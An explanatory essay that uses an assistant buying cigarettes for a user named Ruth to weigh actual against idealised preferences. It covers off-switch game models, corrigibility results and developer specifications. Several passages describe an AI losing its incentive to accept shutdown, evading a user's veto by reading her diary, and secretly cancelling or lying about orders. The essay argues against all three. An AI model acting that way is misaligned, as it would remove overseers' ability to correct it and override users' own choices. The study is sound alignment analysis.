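Suppose Ruth's orders match her idealised preferences 85% of the time, and the assistant's predictions match them 80% of the time. Even by the idealised standard, the assistant would then do better by always obeying her than by always following its predictions. It might do better still by overruling her only when it was very confident, but only if its confidence were a good guide to when it was right.

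Even if the assistant always obeys, the standard affects which facts it mentions, what it buys when Ruth leaves the choice to it, and how the developer measures success. A developer who cared only about actual preferences could count every order as a success, while one who cared about idealised preferences would need to ask Ruth a month later.

Ruth may be entitled to decide about her own smoking even if the assistant would decide better, because accuracy alone doesn't determine who should decide. Similarly, a grandmaster watching a friend's chess game may see a better move but has no right to play it.

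### Reasons to act on the idealised preference

Addiction is the clearest case of conflict between actual and idealised preferences. An unwilling addict who orders a drug during a craving hates wanting it, and an assistant that supplies it helps them act on a desire they reject. The assistant could avoid this without predicting anyone's idealised preferences if the addict had told it, on a calm morning, to refuse their evening orders. It would then be following an actual preference that the addict had earlier. This works well for people who make such arrangements, but it doesn't help an addict who never makes one, perhaps because of the addiction.

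False beliefs are another reason to depart from a person's actual preference. If Ruth orders cigarettes because she thinks light smoking is harmless, the assistant can usually just tell her the truth and let her choose again. But corrections don't always work. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites evidence that repetition makes false claims feel truer, so an assistant that goes along with a mistake may strengthen it. Sometimes there is no time to explain, as when someone is about to drink petrol they think is gin. Stopping them for a moment seems right, because they would almost certainly be grateful a few seconds later.

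People also regret things they asked an AI to help with, as some users did after sending messages that a chatbot had drafted. If the assistant could foresee the regret, it could prevent it. However, regret gives one-sided evidence. Ruth can regret a cigarette she smoked, but if the assistant cancels her order for a packet, she will never find out whether she would have enjoyed a quiet evening smoking on the back step. An assistant that learned only from reported regrets would overrule people too often.

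### Reasons to act on the actual preference

People want to run their own lives, even when they run them badly. Gabriel includes autonomy among the goods that most accounts of well-being recognise. A defender of idealised preferences can reply that these preferences already take account of autonomy. If a wiser Ruth would want people to leave her alone, the assistant serves her idealised preferences by leaving her alone. But this makes her independence depend on what the wiser Ruth happens to think. Even if the wiser Ruth would want someone to lock the cigarettes away, the actual Ruth has not agreed to it, and most people would think her agreement matters.

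The assistant may also be wrong about what Ruth would want. Ruth makes mistakes too, but comparing how often each of them is right isn't enough, because their mistakes have different effects. When Ruth misjudges what she wants, she can notice and order something else next week. If a developer's model undervalues smoking with a relative, it may make the same mistake for a million people, none of whom can easily find out why their orders keep disappearing.

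Claims about what someone "really" wants are also easy to abuse. A supermarket's assistant could claim that on reflection Ruth would prefer the shop's own brand, and she would have no way to check. Actual preferences can be manipulated too, since it is often easier to give someone a craving than to change their considered opinion. The risk of manipulation is therefore not a clear reason to act on actual preferences, but it is a reason to make the assistant explain its reasons to Ruth, so that she can judge whether she shares them.

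Irreversible decisions call for a different kind of caution. Ruth can get a packet tomorrow if the assistant wrongly refuses to buy one today, but she may never get her house back if it wrongly sells it because it thinks she would be happier in the country. Obeying a request can also be irreversible. For example, someone could ask an assistant at two in the morning to delete every photograph of a former partner. In both cases it is usually best to wait and check, whether the assistant serves actual or idealised preferences.

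### When the person says no

Armstrong expects that people will almost inevitably say "no" if an AI tells them what they really prefer. He treats this mainly as a problem for constructing the utility function, but it also matters for what the AI does next.

Ruth could mean several things by it. She may be pointing out that the prediction missed something, for instance that her evening cigarette gives her the only ten minutes she has to herself. In that case the assistant should revise the prediction. She may accept that she would think differently after a month's reflection and still want to smoke tonight. Or she may object to the assistant deciding for her at all, even if it chose what she would have chosen.

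The assistant can ask her which of these she means. It should not treat every "no" as a sign that she is fooling herself, because then nothing she said could count against its theory of her. To check for this, the assistant can try to specify, before it speaks to her, which answers would make it revise that theory.

Armstrong thinks that people's other preferences should stop an AI from forcibly changing people so that they agree with it. This protection works only if the AI gives those preferences enough weight, which it might fail to do. It therefore seems safer to treat Ruth's refusal as a separate rule than as one more preference to weigh. If she says "no" to a proposal about her own life, the assistant doesn't carry it out, whatever the synthesis recommends and even though she will sometimes regret refusing.

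### The off-switch game

Two early models are about when an AI trying to serve someone would let that person overrule it. Both are dated, because they describe an AI that assigns explicit probabilities to what a person might want, whereas companies train today's assistants mostly on people's ratings and written principles. But the models are still the clearest account of why deferring to a person might help an AI serve them better.

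In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed, an AI is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*. The AI doesn't know *U*, but the person has some idea of it. The AI can act at once, switch itself off (which has a value of 0), or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the AI off. If π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*, the AI's gain from letting them decide is

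Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The first term is the expected value if the person decides, and the second is the best the AI can expect if it decides itself. A rational person allows exactly the actions that are good for them. The gain from letting the person decide is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad. The AI has no reason to resist being switched off, because the person would switch it off only if the action were harmful.

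Suppose the action is cancelling Ruth's packet, and *U* measures its value by her idealised preferences. The assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that cancelling is worth 4 to her, and a 30% chance that it is worth −6 because she has a reason the assistant doesn't know about. Leaving the order alone is worth 0. Cancelling without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1. If Ruth always decides correctly, proposing the cancellation to her has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so the gain from deferring is 1.8.

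But suppose Ruth decides correctly only with probability *q*. Proposing the cancellation is then worth 2.8*q* − 1.8(1 − *q*), which is more than 1 only if *q* is above about 0.61. If the assistant were 95% sure that cancelling was good for her, *q* would have to be above about 0.93. The more confident the assistant is, the more reliable Ruth has to be before it consults her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for an AI whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

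Δ = *σ*²E[π′(*U*)] − |*μ*|P(*C*)

Here π′(*U*) measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as it gets better, and P(*C*) is the probability that they overrule the AI's best guess. The first term is what the AI gains from the information in the person's decisions, and the second is what it would expect to lose if they overruled it at random. An AI that is certain of *U* gains nothing from that information, so it defers only to a perfectly rational person.

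Sometimes an AI shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Ruth is not a toddler, but the model captures that difference only in how good her decisions are. Under the model, the assistant has a reason to defer to her only while she is a useful source of information. Someone who thinks she has a right to decide needs an argument from outside the model.

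A designer also cannot secure deference simply by making the AI very unsure of itself. In simulations, the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The result also assumes that the person's decision is the AI's only source of information. If the assistant could learn more by reading Ruth's diary, it might have an incentive to avoid her veto, read the diary and then decide for itself.

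### When inference beats obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that uses past orders to infer what the person wants. The second robot estimates how much the person cares about various features of the options, then picks the option that scores best. If its model is right, it does at least as well as the obedient robot on average, and strictly better unless the person is perfectly rational. In the long run it follows an order only when the order is the best option. The more mistakes a person makes, the more they eventually gain from such a robot, although the robot takes longer to learn what they want.

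These results depend on what counts as a mistake. The person in the model is *noisily rational*, meaning that they make errors at random, but serious ones less often. Ruth's craving comes back most Fridays, so a robot that assumed her errors were random would conclude that she likes cigarettes. It would correct her order if she asked for twenty packets when she meant two, but it would not help her quit.

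The advantage can also disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In the simulations, a robot that was missing features obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than a purely obedient one. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than a purely obedient one. Suppose the assistant's model of Ruth contains only money and health, assumes that she wants both, and leaves out her conversation with her brother. No weighting of the two would make a packet of cigarettes a good purchase, so the assistant would treat every packet as a slip.

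Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect this. The robot obeys for a trial period, such as the first ten orders, and checks whether it can explain each order on its own using its model. If it can't explain many of them, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. This is a good habit for Ruth's assistant, because when it can't explain her choices, its model of her may be wrong. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience.

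### What later work changed

Several later results show that the reasons for deferring can easily fail. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives examples in which a programmer's error in describing what people might want removes the AI's incentive to follow a shutdown command. An AI that is sure of something false may learn nothing from a person's attempt to stop it. Carey recommends designs whose safety depends on fewer assumptions, such as a design that relies on one small component that engineers have checked. *Human Control* (2023) gives sufficient conditions for a value-learning AI to shut down when it should. Two of these are that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the AI knows what the person has observed. Ruth's assistant would rarely meet the second condition, since it doesn't see what happens at home.

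The original game also assumed that the person knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the AI knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

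| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks permission, the person does best by saying yes only when they have the new version, and the average value is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So an AI that shares the person's goals may do better by sometimes not asking, even though the person is perfectly rational.

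The problem disappears if the AI can tell the person everything it has observed, because the person can then safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount of information, can sometimes make the AI defer less. Ruth's assistant should therefore explain what it knows when it asks her to decide. If it has just read that her brother is coming tomorrow, it should tell her so when it asks, "Shall I cancel this?"

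Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that if a person's rationality is limited, an AI will remain under their supervision only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what they want, rather than producing a single best guess. They also show that when researchers make people choose between options they can't compare, those people may choose one option today and the other tomorrow, which makes them look irrational. Ruth, for example, may have no settled view on how a quiet cigarette compares with a slightly healthier heart. If the assistant took her wavering as poor judgement, it would defer to her less on a question where it had no better answer to offer.

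Other researchers doubt that an AI's wish to serve someone is a secure enough basis for deference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five standard criteria for a correctable AI in every situation of a broad class. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions strict priority, so that no gain on a task, however large, could justify evading one. Ruth could always halt her assistant, but the assistant wouldn't have to obey every other order, and might sometimes question her shopping list.

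*The Veto Variable* (2026) still accepts that an AI has a reason to preserve people's ability to correct it if the AI is properly unsure of its goal and regards people as a reliable source of information about that goal. It also discusses Christiano's suggestion that developers could train a stable habit of deference by rewarding deference directly. Such a habit would not depend on the AI calculating each time that deferring was worthwhile.

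The person also has to choose which decisions to leave to the AI. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines when someone should delegate to an AI whose goals may not quite match their own. The answer depends on the AI's goals, accuracy and abilities, and can differ between kinds of decision. Ruth might let the assistant choose her vegetables without asking her, but make the decisions about cigarettes herself.

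### Changing the target

Some researchers think neither actual nor idealised preferences should be the target. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a substitute.

Gabriel prefers to align AI with principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements. A principle can combine a person's instructions with fixed limits. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, leaves people free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. Under that principle, the assistant would buy Ruth's cigarettes without needing to know what a wiser Ruth would think. Ruth would also know the rule in advance and could argue against it. But the designer would have to work out which principles people would endorse on reflection,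 and so would again have to decide how much reflection to imagine and of what kind. This may be easier for principles than for Ruth's preferences, because people can debate a few public rules more thoroughly than a prediction about what she would want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should follow the standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. They think this already happens to some extent. When companies pay people to compare a chatbot's answers, they usually ask which answer is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which one the rater personally prefers. A general assistant would be held to the standard of a good assistant, which doesn't assume it knows what someone wants and helps them make hard choices without pretending that one option is best. It respects the values behind their requests, lets those values change, and takes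 other people into account.

This rules out many actions, including cancelling Ruth's order in secret, but it doesn't settle what to do about the order. A good assistant respects both her autonomy, which favours buying the packet, and her deeper values, which may favour helping her quit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that values *can* take priority over immediate requests, but not when. They also suggest that an AI can safely use a single numerical score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to trade quality against price. But Ruth's packet is on a grocery list, so even a narrow task can contain this kind of conflict.

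Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that would apply whatever people prefer. The AI should aim to be competent, meaning that it solves the user's problem, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It should never breach these limits to get better results, and it can refuse when every available action would breach them. Beyond this minimum, it can adapt to people's different values.

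Honesty is the most important limit here. An AI that cared only about results would find that some lies help people, since patients are more likely to stick to a treatment when their confidence in it is inflated. It might tell Ruth that the shop had run out of cigarettes. Kazeev and Phan compare such lies to flattery, which is also deception but aims to win approval rather than improve outcomes. They would let the assistant choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest doctor does, but not make things up.

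This seems right, and it would prevent the most worrying kind of paternalism. But buying cigarettes is legal, and the assistant can be completely honest whether it buys them or refuses. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines what counts as success, and that choosing the goal is a legitimate matter of values when the goal is in dispute. Ruth has two goals, and the floor restricts how the assistant may treat her but doesn't determine which goal it should serve.

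### What developers now write

AI companies have had to take a position because such conflicts arise every day in the use of their models. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to consider users' immediate desires, deeper goals and long-term well-being, while respecting their right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy. Anthropic makes limited use of idealised preferences, treating reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. It also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, which counts against Armstrong's idea of subtly steering people towards a utility function.

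OpenAI's October 2026 update to its Model Spec makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and should treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of those values. This resembles the combination described earlier, in which something deeper than the instruction defines success but the model normally acts on the instruction. Ruth is a hard case for this approach because she has given two instructions, one to help her quit and one to buy the packet.

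Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026, places more emphasis on control. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, THE Journal reported that month. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task if it can complete it only by getting round the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

All three companies want people to be able to oversee and correct the model, but they emphasise different things. Anthropic gives the most detailed guidance on weighing a user's welfare against their wishes. Microsoft's rules would guarantee that Ruth could stop her assistant, but they don't specify which of her wishes it should serve. None of these provisions instructs a model to put its prediction of what someone would want on reflection above that person's clear and informed choice about their own life.

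### When to comply, inform, ask, delay or decline

The arguments support an assistant that follows present instructions by default and uses idealised preferences mainly to decide when to say something before acting. The assistant can choose among five responses.

| Response | When it is appropriate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | The choice mainly affects Ruth, she knows the important facts, and the harm if she is wrong is limited | She has decided not to quit after all, and orders a packet |
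| Inform | She seems to be missing a fact that could change her mind | She says that light smoking is harmless |
| Ask | Her own wishes conflict, and her answer could change what the assistant does | She wants to quit but orders a packet, and her brother may be coming |
| Delay | A mistake would be hard to undo, waiting costs little, and her present state will probably pass; or she has asked for a delay | Late at night, she tells the assistant to delete all her photographs |
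| Decline | The request would seriously harm someone else, or do her grave and lasting harm while she is in no state to decide; or she has asked the assistant to refuse | She orders cigarettes for her fourteen-year-old nephew |

The assistant should use the mildest response that deals with the problem. If telling Ruth about the risk to her heart is enough, it shouldn't delay her order as well. It also needs to be open about what it is doing, because if it delays the order and blames a delivery problem, it is refusing her request without giving her a chance to argue.

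On the Friday when Ruth's brother isn't visiting, the assistant could say, "You asked me to help you quit. Do you still want these?" and buy the packet if she says yes. Its 90% confidence that she would decide otherwise on reflection is a good reason to ask, but not to overrule her answer. Asking every week would soon become nagging, and, as with Mara, a question is worth asking only if the answer might change what the assistant does. Ruth could therefore give it a standing instruction, such as "remind me in the evenings, but never when he's here".

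The case is harder if she has told the assistant to refuse her evening orders and then, during a craving, tells it to lift the ban. Obeying at once would make the ban useless, but never obeying would bind her indefinitely to a decision she made one morning. The best solution is to agree, when she sets the ban, that an instruction to lift it takes effect only after a waiting period, perhaps at noon the next day. If they forgot to agree on one, the assistant could wait until the morning and lift the ban if she still wants it to. A short refusal is easier to justify because she can still walk to the shop. It would be much harder to justify if the assistant also controlled her bank card and she had no other way to pay.
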